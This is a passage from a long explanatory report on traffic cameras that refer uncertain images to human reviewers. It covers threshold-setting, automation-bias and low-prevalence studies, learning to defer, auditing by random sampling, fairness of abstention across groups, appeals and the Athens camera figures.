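The upper threshold falls because the formula counts the offenders a reviewer misses against referral. Among a thousand images at 0.99, the reviewer would prevent nearly all of the ten wrongful fines but would also let 99 offenders go. With a perfect reviewer, the harm of a missed offence had no effect on this threshold, but with this reviewer, raising that harm from 40 to 400 would lower the threshold to about 0.90. An operator shouldn't follow the formula here. A reviewer who overlooks offenders doesn't make any photograph stronger evidence against a driver, so the minimum standard of proof should keep the upper threshold where it was.

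The standard of proof also matters inside the band. At a p of 0.23, about 7% of the reviewer's fines would be wrong. If the operator wanted no more than one wrongful fine in 1,000 at every score, this reviewer could take only cases with a p above about 0.957. More accurate reviewers would widen that range, but hiring more reviewers with the same accuracy would not.

The 2% is also an average, and the referred images are the hard ones. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people recruited online whether wildlife-camera photographs that a model had referred contained an animal. Individual volunteers who had labelled the wider collection were right about 96% of the time, but the participants, working without help, were right only 58.4% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

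They were different people, and the researchers had chosen the images so that the model was wrong on half of them, which makes the drop hard to interpret. A comparison within the experiment is more informative. When participants did not see the model's answer, they were right on 66.3% of the images the model had classified correctly but on only 50.5% of those it had got wrong, which is no better than chance. A traffic reviewer may likewise be right about 98% of innocent drivers overall but much less often about those who have a hand at their ear.

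### Following the machine, or ignoring it

Seeing the software's answer can make a reviewer less accurate. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image looks. Each mammogram came with a rating that the radiologists believed an AI system had suggested. The first ten suggestions were correct, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

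| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they don't show how well the radiologists would have done alone. The review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) adds that the AI was simulated and that the numbers can't be applied directly to practice. The figures probably fit some camera reviewers better than others. Queensland's supplier staff reject about 95% of the flags they see and have little reason to trust them, whereas the revenue office receives mostly real offences and could fall into the habit of agreeing.

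*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) reports a smaller experiment that did include unaided readings. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI marks. On scans where the AI raised a false alarm, inexperienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable without the marks and 23.3% with them. Very experienced readers called 63.3% unremarkable either way. Each percentage comes from only 30 readings, but the direction matches the mammography study. The result is relevant to fines because a false alarm is the kind of advice that leads to a wrongful one.

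The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found this bias and four that did not. All four that did not find it used experts on tasks close to their normal work. The survey suggests that many participants in the other studies may have had little reason to check the advice properly. A trained officer who judges windscreen photographs every day is more like the experts than like these participants.

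Experts can also make the opposite mistake. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's predictions. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists, judged against the average opinion of five chest specialists. Seeing its predictions moved the radiologists' estimates towards the AI's but did not improve their accuracy on average. The predictions made them more accurate when the AI was confident that a disease was absent and less accurate when it was unsure.

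The researchers traced this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement, a tendency that *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026) also found. They also treated its prediction as an independent second opinion, although it was based on the same X-ray. A traffic reviewer could easily make the second mistake. She sees a dark shape and thinks it may be a phone, then feels more certain when she sees a score of 0.6, even though the score is based on the same dark shape.

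Reviewers' habits also change over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced AI that looks for blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the AI's positive findings at first, but only 12% by the second year. Some radiologists rejected half of the positive findings, while others accepted nearly all. The radiologists may have learned to trust a good tool or stopped checking it, but in either case an error rate measured at launch can soon be out of date.

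### How the mix of cases changes the reviewer

A reviewer's error rates also depend on the share of cases in the queue that are real offences. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, people searching pictures missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025).

*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 such comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people needed more evidence before saying they had found one, but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not reliably change. Professionals showed the effect about as strongly as novices. Smaller studies tended to report larger effects, so the average effect is probably somewhat too high.

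The effect was stronger when people learned after each picture whether they had been right. Without that feedback, the opposite can happen. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted single items into categories and, as one category became rare, began to include more doubtful items in it. Deciding whether a cropped grey shape is a phone resembles this task, and traffic reviewers rarely learn whether they were right, so a shortage of phones in the queue could lead them to mistake wallets for phones. But in more realistic tests, such as spotting hazards on the road, withholding feedback mostly just removed people's reluctance to report a target. Camera reviewers would need to be tested to find out which way their judgments drift.

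A queue full of real cases may also make reviewers more likely to report false ones. Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand (2024), in *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence*, gave radiologists 758 mammograms, half of them from women with cancer. The radiologists cleared 67% of the healthy women, while the original screeners, who saw the same images among thousands from healthy women, had cleared 98%. The radiologists also caught more of the cancers, 81% compared with the screeners' 61%. Prevalence may not explain the whole difference, because the radiologists were different people from the screeners and had no earlier images or patient histories. Still, the researchers think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and became quicker to report it.

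When an operator raises the discard threshold, the remaining queue contains a larger share of offenders. If reviewers respond by wrongly fining 10% of innocent drivers instead of 2%, the discard threshold should rise again, to 0.55. The operator therefore has to measure reviewers' error rates on the mix of cases they will see.

### Learning to defer

The cost rule so far treats the reviewer's error rates as the same on every image. In 2018, David Madras, Toniann Pitassi and Richard Zemel introduced *learning to defer*, which trains the software to predict when a human will do better than it would. *Classification with abstention but without disparities* (Schreuder and Chzhen, 2021) describes this method as a form of abstention in which the loss from abstaining depends on what the human would decide.

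In the version that Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag published in 2020, the network has a third output, "refer", next to "offence" and "no offence". Every training image comes with the true answer and a reviewer's answer. The loss for one image is

−log(probability of the true answer) − [the reviewer was right] × log(probability of "refer"),

where the bracket is 1 if the reviewer was right and 0 otherwise. Suppose the driver is innocent and the network gives 0.5 to "no offence", 0.1 to "offence" and 0.4 to "refer". If the reviewer cleared the driver, the loss is 0.69 + 0.92, or 1.61, and training moves probability from "offence" to "refer", because the loss is lowest when "no offence" and "refer" are both 0.5. If the reviewer wrongly fined the driver, the second term disappears and training raises "no offence" at the expense of "refer". With enough examples, the network refers an image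 when the reviewer is more likely to be right about it than the network is.

The system can then treat two images with the same score differently. Suppose the model is 90% sure of an offence in both. If reviewers are right on 99% of images like the first, the system refers it. If the second is full of glare and reviewers are right on only 70% of such images, the system decides the case itself and fines the driver on 90% confidence, which is far too low for a fine. The loss counts every mistake equally and doesn't account for the standard of proof. For fines, it would be safer to estimate the reviewer's two error rates for each type of image, include them in the cost rule, and keep the fixed minimum score for automatic fines.

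The method also needs records of reviewers' decisions on images whose true answer is known from another source, which camera programmes rarely have. If the reviewer's own decision were used as the true answer, every decision would count as correct. The true answer could come from staged photographs, or from several people agreeing on it using better images. Mistakes are also rare. A reviewer who wrongly fines 2% of innocent drivers makes about 20 such mistakes in a thousand images of innocent drivers, too few to learn which kinds of image cause them.

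Bondi and colleagues used a simpler rule that needs less data. It refers every image whose score falls between two thresholds. They chose the thresholds by trying every pair on a grid and keeping the pair with the highest combined accuracy of model and human, within a cap on referrals. With 1% of images referred, the model was right on 97.8% of those it kept and 57.7% of those it referred. They estimated that reviewing only the referred images would take about three hours a month instead of 302.

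Both approaches can fail when the reviewers change. A system that learned from someone who is good at spotting empty hands will keep sending such images to a replacement who is not. The same person may also behave differently once the system is running, because referral changes the mix of cases they see. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, criticise earlier work, including Mozannar and Sontag's, for leaving out how people's beliefs and effort respond to the cases they receive. Schreuder and Chzhen warn that methods like theirs implicitly assume the human will treat the referred cases accurately and fairly. They also note that Madras and colleagues' method can't directly control how many cases it refers.

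For a camera programme with ordinary staff turnover, team averages for each type of image work better than a model of each reviewer. The operator should measure the averages again whenever the staff or the thresholds change.

### Choices in designing the review

The reviewer of a doubtful image should be told that the software could not decide, but should not see its prediction or score. In Bondi and colleagues' experiment, each participant judged 80 images. They were told only that the model had referred the image for 20 of them, only the model's prediction for another 20, both for 20, and neither for 20. People did best when told only about the referral, getting 61.9% right, compared with 58.4% when told nothing. When they saw only the prediction and it was wrong, they got 41.9% right, which is worse than guessing.

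*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) found that withholding an AI's wrong predictions only partly restored clinicians' accuracy. In the study, 259 clinicians treated simulated patients who might have any of three conditions, and the AI could give a prediction for some conditions and withhold it for others. On the conditions where the AI was wrong, clinicians chose the right treatment 62% of the time without AI, 50% when they saw its prediction and 55% when they were told it was deferring to them. Unnecessary treatment returned to its original level when the AI deferred, but the share of patients who missed a treatment they needed rose from 31% to 42%. Some clinicians may have taken a withheld prediction to mean that the patient didn't have the condition.

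A camera that checks for phones and seatbelts could have the same problem. If it reports a missing seatbelt and abstains on the phone, the reviewer may pay less attention to the phone. Missing an offence is the less serious mistake here, but the operator can avoid it by presenting the two questions separately.

Some evidence also supports showing reviewers the AI's answer. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, people judged whether statements were true. When they had to decide every statement, they were significantly more accurate if they saw the AI's assessment. But when the AI decided the cases it was confident about, showing people its assessment of the rest was hardly better than hiding it. Even a clear-only camera clears the cases it is confident about before a reviewer sees anything, so the reviewer probably gains less from seeing the score.

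Hiding the score is not enough in a clear-only system, because the reviewer knows that the software has flagged everything in the queue. Mixing in some images that the software cleared would make being in the queue weaker evidence of an offence. If the operator still wants reviewers to use the score, it should appear only after they have recorded a first decision. *Cue relevance drives early quitting in visual search* (2024) cites research in which readers of medical images relied too much on computer marks, especially when the marks were there from the start.

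**One reviewer or two.** A second reviewer could see only the cases that the first would fine, with a fine requiring both to agree. If their mistakes were independent, they would wrongly fine 0.04% of innocent drivers instead of 2%, but miss 19% of offenders instead of 10%. The discard threshold would fall from 0.23 to about 0.07, even with the cost of the extra reviews included. If the second reviewer repeated half of the first one's wrongful fines, the threshold would fall only to about 0.17, which is another reason to hide the first reviewer's decision from the second. Experimental evidence on second reviewers is limited. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reports that studies disagree about whether a second searcher reduces the misses that rare targets cause. Those studies were mainly about misses, not false accusations.

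**Planted test images.** Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in only 10% of the ordinary trials. Adding 50 trials with known targets and feedback helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary trials, without a noticeable rise in false alarms. In a later experiment, the benefit was largely limited to targets that resembled the planted ones. Airports similarly project fake weapons into X-ray images of luggage.

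A camera operator shouldn't simply copy this, because planted targets seem to work by making targets appear more common, and a reviewer who thinks offences are common may fine more innocent people. Most of the planted images should therefore show innocent drivers who look guilty, with wallets, ice packs or hands at their ears. The reviewer's decisions on these images also provide the error rate used in the cost rule. If a reviewer correctly clears all of 149 such images, we can be 95% confident that their wrongful-fine rate on images of that kind is at most 2%.

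**Time per image.** The experiments don't show how many seconds a reviewer needs. In Al-Bazzaz and colleagues' study, showing radiologists the AI's results cut their average reading time from 21 seconds to 13, and they cleared more healthy women but found fewer cancers. Becker and colleagues report that forcing people to wait before answering does not solve the rare-target problem. Extra time is worthwhile only if it reduces mistakes. If a review took twice as long and cost 4 instead of 2, but halved the reviewer's rate of wrongful fines to 1%, it would be worthwhile for images scoring below 0.5 but not for stronger ones. A daily quota that gives every image the same few seconds prevents reviewers from spending longer on the images where it would help.

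A reviewer with the legal power to drop a case may not use it if dropping a case takes extra effort. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and corrected fewer of the wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. Rejecting a flag should therefore take no more clicks than confirming it, and reviewers should be able to answer "can't tell", which should lead to the case being discarded. Managers shouldn't reward reviewers for agreeing with the software.

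According to the Radiological Society of North America, Dratsch suggests making users feel accountable for their own decisions, which seems sensible for officers who sign fines. He also suggests showing the probability of each output. This seems less promising for referred images, because radiologists in a study by Agarwal and colleagues saw probabilities and still did worse when the AI was unsure.

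Other frames or a few seconds of video would probably help a traffic reviewer more than a more elaborate display of the model's prediction. The nearest equivalent in the X-ray experiment was the patient's clinical history, which brought radiologists' estimates 4% closer to the specialists' judgement, while the AI's predictions brought no average gain. Suppose the extra footage cut wrongful fines to 0.5% and misses to 5%, and raised the cost of a review to 3. The expected cost of referral would then be 5 at every probability, and the range of probabilities worth referring would widen to 0.125–0.9875.

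A reviewer can be given better evidence without being shown the model's prediction. Agarwal and colleagues calculated the cheapest way to divide the X-rays, pricing a human reading at 10 dollars. Most cases went to either the AI alone or a radiologist alone, and few went to a radiologist who could see the AI's prediction. The exact split doesn't transfer to traffic cameras, because their radiologists treated a false alarm as about half as bad as a missed disease, while for fines a false alarm is worse than a miss.

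### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. He found that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies require, and that the policies give governments cover to use faulty or controversial algorithms, because the promise of a human check makes the system look safe. The policies also shift the blame for mistakes from the agency and its supplier to the human reviewer.

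This could happen with traffic cameras. A minister who can say that a human checks every fine faces less pressure to publish how many are wrong. When a wrongful fine is discovered, the agency can blame the reviewer, even if it gave that reviewer a cropped picture already labelled "mobile phone" and three seconds to decide.

Green wants an agency to justify using an algorithm at all, and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works, before the public and its representatives approve the algorithm. He doesn't conclude that the software should decide alone.

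One reply accepts most of his evidence but still keeps a human reviewer. Johann Laux argued in 2024 that institutions should expect overseers to fail and plan for it, much as democracies divide power because they don't fully trust officials. He separates oversight that is part of making a decision from oversight that corrects it afterwards, since each needs different safeguards. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) likewise treats oversight as a problem of organisational design first and interface design second. It recommends layered oversight, with humans approving individual decisions where the stakes are high and reviewing overall performance elsewhere.

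Green may be too pessimistic about reviewers who see mostly false alarms. Experts on familiar tasks often resist bad advice, and Queensland's reviewers reject the great majority of flags. But rejecting many obvious mistakes is little evidence of how well reviewers judge the harder cases they accept, which are the ones that become fines.

Green's demand for evidence is also unusually easy to meet here. Before it fines anyone, an agency can photograph a thousand volunteers holding wallets, put the pictures in the queue and count how many its reviewers would fine. It couldn't stage a thousand welfare claims or bail hearings as convincingly. An agency that hasn't run this test shouldn't offer human review as a reason to approve its cameras.

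## Auditing the system and hearing appeals

A camera operator learns about only some of its software's mistakes. It finds out about an error when a reviewer rejects a flag. If the software clears an offender, the error goes unnoticed because the camera deletes the picture and the offender has no reason to complain. The operator discovers a wrongful automatic fine only if the driver contests it, and some innocent drivers will pay instead.

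This missing feedback also affects training. Queensland's supplier uses its staff's answers to improve the software, but the staff label only the images that the software has flagged. Their answers can teach it to stop flagging wallets, but not to find the phones it overlooks. The Queensland Audit Office lists other checks, including contract targets for how accurately the software selects photographs for human review, and quarterly supplier meetings that the revenue office attends. The revenue office never handles images that the software cleared, so its comments can't reveal missed offences either.

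### A random sample from every branch

An audit should therefore draw cases at random from everything the system does, including the images it clears. The invented network in the staffing example photographs a million drivers a day, fines automatically above 0.995, refers cases between 0.10 and 0.995, and discards the rest. If its reviewers made no mistakes, it would catch about 22,200 offenders in a 30-day month. An audit of one month might look like this:

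| Branch | Cases in the month | Random sample | What the sample can show, with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleared, score below 0.05 | 29.9 million | 40,400 | If it contains no offence, the software misses at most one offender here for every ten the system catches |
| Discarded, score 0.05 to 0.10 | 27,000 | 600 | The share of real offences, to within about two percentage points |
| Referred, then dropped | about 23,000 | 400 | If it contains no offence, reviewers wrongly dropped fewer than 1% |
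| Referred, then fined | about 13,000 | 400 | If four fines are wrong, the true share is between 0.3% and 2.5% |
| Fined automatically | 9,000 | 2,995 | If none is wrong, at most one in 1,000 is |

The sample of cleared images has to be large because missed offences are rare. If the system missed one offender for every ten it caught, there would be about 2,220 missed offenders in 29.9 million images, or one in 13,500. A sample of 40,400 would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. An auditor who checked only 3,000 images and found no offences could not rule out 29,900 missed offences, which is more than the system catches.

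At five seconds per image, the large sample takes about 56 hours. Checkers can overlook rare offences just as reviewers do, so the auditor should mix in images of staged offences and count how many the checkers find. If they find only 80%, the operator has to adjust its estimate for the offences they miss.

Sampling some branches more heavily than others causes no bias as long as the auditor records each branch's sampling rate. The 600 cases sampled between 0.05 and 0.10 are one in 45 of the cases in that branch, so each offence found among them represents 45. If the checkers find 42, the estimate is 1,890 missed offences for the month.

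The checkers also need better evidence than the original reviewer had. They should see every frame at full resolution, but not what the system decided. Tony Guerrero of the Queensland Audit Office advises executives who lack confidence in their oversight of AI to seek an independent review. For cameras, that would mean checkers who work for neither the supplier nor the fining office.

### The conflict with quick deletion

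Many programmes delete the pictures that such an audit needs. The New South Wales government says it permanently deletes images the software rejects, typically within an hour, according to iTnews' *TfNSW extends deal for mobile phone detection cameras*. New Zealand's average-speed cameras photograph every passing vehicle and keep each picture for three days if the vehicle wasn't speeding, according to NZTA's *Information our safety cameras capture*. In England, the privacy notice for National Highways' *Mobile Phone and Seatbelt Detection Trial (ends March 2025)* lists images of a vehicle's occupants among the data the trial may collect "if a potential offence is identified". A programme that kept only those images would have none of cleared vehicles to sample.

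There are good privacy reasons for these rules. Before the New South Wales trial, the state's Privacy Commissioner advised the transport agency to keep images as briefly as possible and to crop or pixelate them, according to the Information and Privacy Commission NSW. In Queensland, IIS Partners considered the privacy risk inherently high because the cameras take potentially sensitive pictures of much of the population. It counted quick deletion among the protections that reduce this risk.

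The audit can fit within an hour, however. Checking 40,400 images over a month means checking about 56 an hour, which takes less than five minutes. The system could pick one cleared image in 740 at random, remove the number plate and the exact time, and show it to a checker on duty. The operator would then delete the image on the usual schedule and keep only the checker's answer, the score, the site and the software version. The checker would have no time to ask for a second opinion on a difficult image, but the operator could report those cases as undecided.

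This would still reduce drivers' privacy somewhat. In Queensland, pictures of drivers whom the software clears need not leave the camera, but an audit would send some of them to a stranger. The operator should tell the public about this, and the law should forbid using the sample to fine anyone, although the operator couldn't do that anyway without the number plates. For audited fines, however, the operator has to keep the driver's identity so that it can cancel and refund any fine the audit finds to be wrong, whether or not the driver appealed.

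### When abstention helps one group less

An audit that reports a single error rate can hide a group of drivers for whom the system works badly. Suppose the software flags 10,000 drivers for not wearing a seatbelt, and 1,000 of them are wearing dark tops, against which a dark belt is hard to see. The operator applies one confidence threshold to everybody and refers the cases below it to a human.

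| | Light tops | Dark tops | All drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Wrong if the system fines everyone flagged | 450 (5%) | 200 (20%) | 650 (6.5%) |
| Fined above the threshold | 7,200 | 600 | 7,800 |
| Wrong among those fines | 72 (1%) | 108 (18%) | 180 (2.3%) |

The overall error rate falls by almost two-thirds, but drivers in dark tops gain little. They receive 8% of the automatic fines and 60% of the wrongful ones. The threshold removes cases in which the model's confidence is low, but when a belt doesn't show against a dark top, the model is wrong with high confidence. The system also refers 40% of these drivers' cases to a reviewer, compared with 20% for other drivers.

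Early evidence that this happens in practice comes from Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*. They tested five collections of photographs, X-rays and text in which models are known to rely on misleading clues. In the X-rays, for example, patients with fluid around the lung often have a chest tube, so a model can learn to detect the tube and miss patients who have not been treated yet.

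Abstaining improved average accuracy on all five datasets. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, having the model answer only half the cases raised accuracy from 65% to 75% for the worst-served group and from 77% to 95% for the next worst. But on a test of identifying hair colour in celebrity photographs, the worst-served group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. Jones and colleagues proved that a group's accuracy will fall in this way if the model is wrong about the group more than half the time and its confidence follows a common symmetrical pattern. The model's most confident answers about that group are then the most likely to be wrong.

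As a remedy, the researchers tested evening out accuracy across groups before adding abstention. They trained models to reduce the error of whichever group was doing worst, and abstention then improved accuracy for the worst-served groups too. This method needs group labels during training, which may be sensitive when they record race or disability but are harmless when they record shirt colour.

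Schreuder and Chzhen instead adjust a finished model by giving each group its own thresholds. The operator chooses how often the system may abstain in each group, and the method equalises the share of positive predictions across groups among the cases the system decides. On credit records for 1,000 people in Germany, abstaining on 1% of cases made the model much fairer without reducing its accuracy. But equal shares are the wrong aim for fines, because one group may commit more offences than another. The method also needs each person's group as an input, so a camera system would have to estimate the driver's sex or skin tone.

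Lenders and colleagues tested abstention on American income records, with a model that decided 80% of cases. Abstaining on uncertain cases raised accuracy from 0.78 to 0.83. But the model wrongly predicted a low income more often for black women than for white men. The two error rates differed by 0.4, a wider gap than without abstention. Their own method also looks for predictions that seem unfair by comparing each person with the most similar people in other groups, and it can show a reviewer that comparison. This method reduced the gap to 0.2, with an accuracy of 0.80.

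A traffic camera operator shouldn't copy the whole method, because when a prediction looks both unfair and uncertain, the software reverses it without human review. Reversing a "no offence" prediction would mean fining a driver whom the model had cleared.

None of these experiments used photographs of drivers, so an operator has to run its own tests. Clothing is the easiest factor to test, because volunteers can sit in the same car with the same belt and change their tops. The software can also measure the contrast between belt and shirt, without classifying the person, and stop issuing automatic fines when that contrast is too low. In the example above, referring all 1,000 drivers in dark tops would reduce the error rate among automatic fines to 1%.

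Auditors need to use the actual camera to test whether error rates differ by skin tone. The phone and seatbelt cameras in New South Wales use an infra-red flash, according to the NSW Government's *View a camera image of your offence*. Skin tones differ less in infra-red than in visible light, so any gap in error rates may be smaller than in ordinary photographs. But a hand may also stand out less from a phone. Older cars can have unusual belts or scratched windscreens, and their owners may be less able to afford a wrongful fine. A splint or an adapted steering control might also look like something a driver is holding.

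Drivers with a medical exemption from wearing a seatbelt can be referred many times even if the software is right about every picture. Someone who passes two cameras a day on 250 days a year could have 500 referrals, and each time a stranger would look at a picture of the inside of their car. In Queensland, the supplier's staff can't check for an exemption first, because the picture they see is cropped to remove the number plate. The cropping protects most drivers, but it also means that staff repeatedly look at pictures of exempt drivers.

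Referral is a burden even if it never leads to a fine. Delay adds to it, because a driver who hears about an incident weeks later may not remember what was on the seat. An audit should compare how often innocent drivers in each group are referred, how long their cases take, and how often they are fined.

### Abstention as a pretext

A dishonest operator could deliberately refer or delay some people's cases and blame the model's uncertainty. *Confidential Guardian* (Rabanser, Shamsabadi and colleagues, 2025) points out that such a model can still give the right answers, so testing accuracy alone would not expose it. They designed a check for confidence that is too low.

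The auditor first collects images with known answers, including enough from any group the operator might be treating differently. The operator's model scores them, and the auditor measures the calibration gap in each confidence bin. If the model is 60% confident about 200 images but right on 190 of them (95%), the gap is 0.35.

The operator could cheat by submitting scores from a different model, so the check uses a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of proving that a statement is true without revealing anything else. The operator commits to one model and proves that the scores came from it, while keeping the model's weights secret.

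Rabanser and colleagues tested a model that estimates age from photographs of faces, manipulated so that it had low confidence for white men. The manipulation left its accuracy at 57% but raised its expected calibration error from 0.067 to 0.173. In the affected confidence bin, confidence and accuracy differed by 0.33.

The proof is slow for image models. Rabanser and colleagues estimated that it would take about 333 seconds and 1.27 gigabytes of data per face photograph on a laptop, so a thousand images would take nearly four days. A government that buys a camera system could avoid the need for a proof by including a right to inspect the model in the contract. The auditor could then confirm that the model is the version used in the cameras and run the images through it directly.

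A failed check calls for an investigation but doesn't prove bad intent, because a model can be badly calibrated by accident. A pass means little if the auditor's images leave out the affected group. Rabanser and colleagues found that detection got worse as they removed images of that group. The check covers only the scores, so an operator could still set a lower referral threshold in one suburb or leave some cases at the bottom of the queue. The auditor also needs the thresholds and waiting times for each site.

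### What a driver needs in order to appeal

A driver can contest a fine effectively only if she knows what the authority thinks it saw. The notice should describe what she allegedly did, for example holding a phone in her right hand above her lap, and mark the place in the picture. She can then answer that the object was a wallet, which she couldn't do if she were given only a classifier score of 0.997. The notice should also state that software selected the image and whether a person then decided the case. She should be able to see the original of every frame that shows her car, including any that seem to help her.

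EU law gives some support for this. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract costing 10 euros a month because of an automated credit check. The credit company told her little about how it had reached its result and said the rest was a trade secret. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the GDPR gives a person in her position a right to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. Without one, she couldn't properly use her right to contest the decision.

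The Court of Justice of the European Union added that handing over a complex formula, or a description of every step, would not be enough. For a credit score, telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough. A company that relies on trade secrets must show the disputed information to the regulator or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. A country can't make a general rule that excludes trade secrets from access. A camera supplier therefore couldn't block access just by calling its software confidential.

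The ruling interprets the GDPR, so it may not apply to police fines, which normally come under the Law Enforcement Directive. The Directive's article on access doesn't mention the logic of a decision, although the preamble lists an explanation among the safeguards for automated decisions. If an officer really decides the case, the right to an explanation may not apply. Operators should give the same reasons either way, because a driver needs them just as much when a human has misread the picture.

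An appeal should go to someone who had no part in the first decision and can cancel the fine. Payment deadlines should pause while the appeal is open. Otherwise, an innocent driver risks a higher fine by waiting for an answer.

### Why the success rate of appeals is not the error rate

The people who appeal are not a random sample of those fined, so the number of successful appeals is not a reliable measure of accuracy, though authorities sometimes cite it as evidence. Each row of the next table starts with 10,000 fines. In every row, innocent drivers win 90% of their appeals and guilty drivers win 5%.

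| Wrongful fines | Innocent drivers who appeal | Guilty drivers who appeal | Appeals | Successful appeals | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30% | 1% | 129 | 32 | 25% |
| 100 | 60% | 10% | 1,050 | 104 | 10% |
| 200 | 5% | 1% | 108 | 14 | 13% |

Between the top row and the middle one, appealing becomes easier and the success rate falls from 25% to 10%, although the system makes just as many mistakes. In the bottom row, wrongful fines have doubled, but so few innocent drivers appeal that the success rate is only 13%. Successful appeals as a share of all fines are no better a measure, since they come to 0.14% in the bottom row, where 2% of fines are wrong. The appeal figures from Western Australia and Greece need the same caution.

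Appeals are still valuable because they can reveal a kind of mistake nobody thought to look for. When a driver shows that the software misread a picture, the operator should check similar fines from the same camera and for the same type of object, and cancel any that are wrong. It should also record why each appeal succeeded, since some succeed for reasons other than a misread picture.

The operator should use the random audit to set the threshold. If the audit shows that more than one in 1,000 fines for a phone on the lap is wrong, the operator should stop automatic fines for that offence until a new threshold has passed a fresh test. A fall in appeals does not justify lowering the threshold, because drivers may have given up on appealing. The operator can add images from appeals to the training data, but should keep a set of audit images that the model never trains on, or later tests will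 overstate the model's accuracy.

### Watching for drift

Between audits, the operator can watch for *drift*, a gradual change in the images or in how well the system handles them. The most useful figures are each camera's flag rate, its referral rate and the share of flags that reviewers reject. If the flag rate and the share rejected rise together, the likely cause is a dirty lens, a moved camera or something new that the system mistakes for an offence. If the flag rate rises but reviewers still reject the usual share, more drivers may be offending, or the reviewers may have become less careful.

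A fall in flags is harder to interpret. Drivers may have put their phones away, as they seem to have done in South Australia, or the software may have stopped detecting them. Checking the sample of cleared images can show which happened, but it may take months to collect enough from one camera. A quicker test is to close a lane and stage offences in a car driven past the camera. If the software normally catches 95% of staged offences and now catches only 20 out of 30, something is clearly wrong.

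### Records to keep

An auditor, a court or a driver can check these things later only if the operator has kept the evidence. For cleared drivers, counts by site and score are enough, apart from the small audit sample. The operator should keep:

- the software version, thresholds and camera settings in use at each site, with the date of every change, the test results behind it and the name of the official who approved it;
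- the number of images cleared, fined, referred and discarded at each site, by score and type of offence;
- the reason for each abstention, what happened to the case next and how long it took;
- every original frame behind a fine, what each reviewer saw and each reviewer's separate decision, until the time for appeals and refunds has passed;
- the sampling rate for each branch of the audit, the checkers' answers and how many staged offences they found;
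- error and referral rates for the groups tested, such as drivers in dark clothing or older cars;
- the grounds and outcome of each appeal, and any similar fines that the operator cancelled as a result;
- a log showing when the system deleted images, including those in the audit sample.

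## What camera programmes have shown

The publicly available figures on existing camera programmes fall far short of the records an auditor would want. Most come from ministers, press reports or leaks, and the same word can mean different things. "Flagged" may mean that software picked out an image, or that the image also passed a first human check. "Overturned" may mean that the camera was wrong, or that an official waived the penalty.

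### Athens: 400 upheld out of how many?

Greece's transport ministry runs eight AI cameras around Athens. The software flags phone use, missing seatbelts, speeding and driving in bus or emergency lanes, and police officers decide which flags become fines. Carscoops' *AI Cameras Fined Empty Seats For Not Wearing Seatbelts* gives leaked figures for April and May 2026. The cameras produced about 13,000 flags, of which officers reviewed 5,500 and upheld 400.

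Carscoops summarises this as a 3% approval rate, which is 400 divided by 13,000. That calculation counts the 7,500 unreviewed flags as rejections.

A further 3,800 of the rejections were speeding cases based on a car's average speed, and Greek law had no provision for fining drivers on that basis. These rejections had nothing to do with image recognition, and the cameras may have measured every speed correctly. Excluding these cases, officers upheld 400 flags and rejected 1,300, mostly for phones and seatbelts.

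| The 400 upheld flags as a share of | Number | Share upheld |
|---|---|---|
| All flags | 13,000 | 3% |
| Flags reviewed | 5,500 | 7% |
| Flags reviewed, without average speed | 1,700 | 24% |

The last row is the closest to a measure of precision, but it covers only the cases that officers had reviewed. The overall share of valid flags could be anywhere from 3%, if none of the unreviewed flags were valid, to 61%, if all of them were. A precision of 24% would rule out automatic fines. It isn't especially low for software that only selects images for people to check, since about 4% of the software's flags in Queensland ended in a fine.

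The software reportedly mistook dark objects for phones and misread drivers who were vaping or changing gear. Shadows and dark clothing also caused errors, and the software could miss a seatbelt against a dark shirt. It even flagged empty front passenger seats as seatbelt offences. Despite the headline, it isn't clear that anyone paid a fine for an empty seat, because officers were there to reject such flags.

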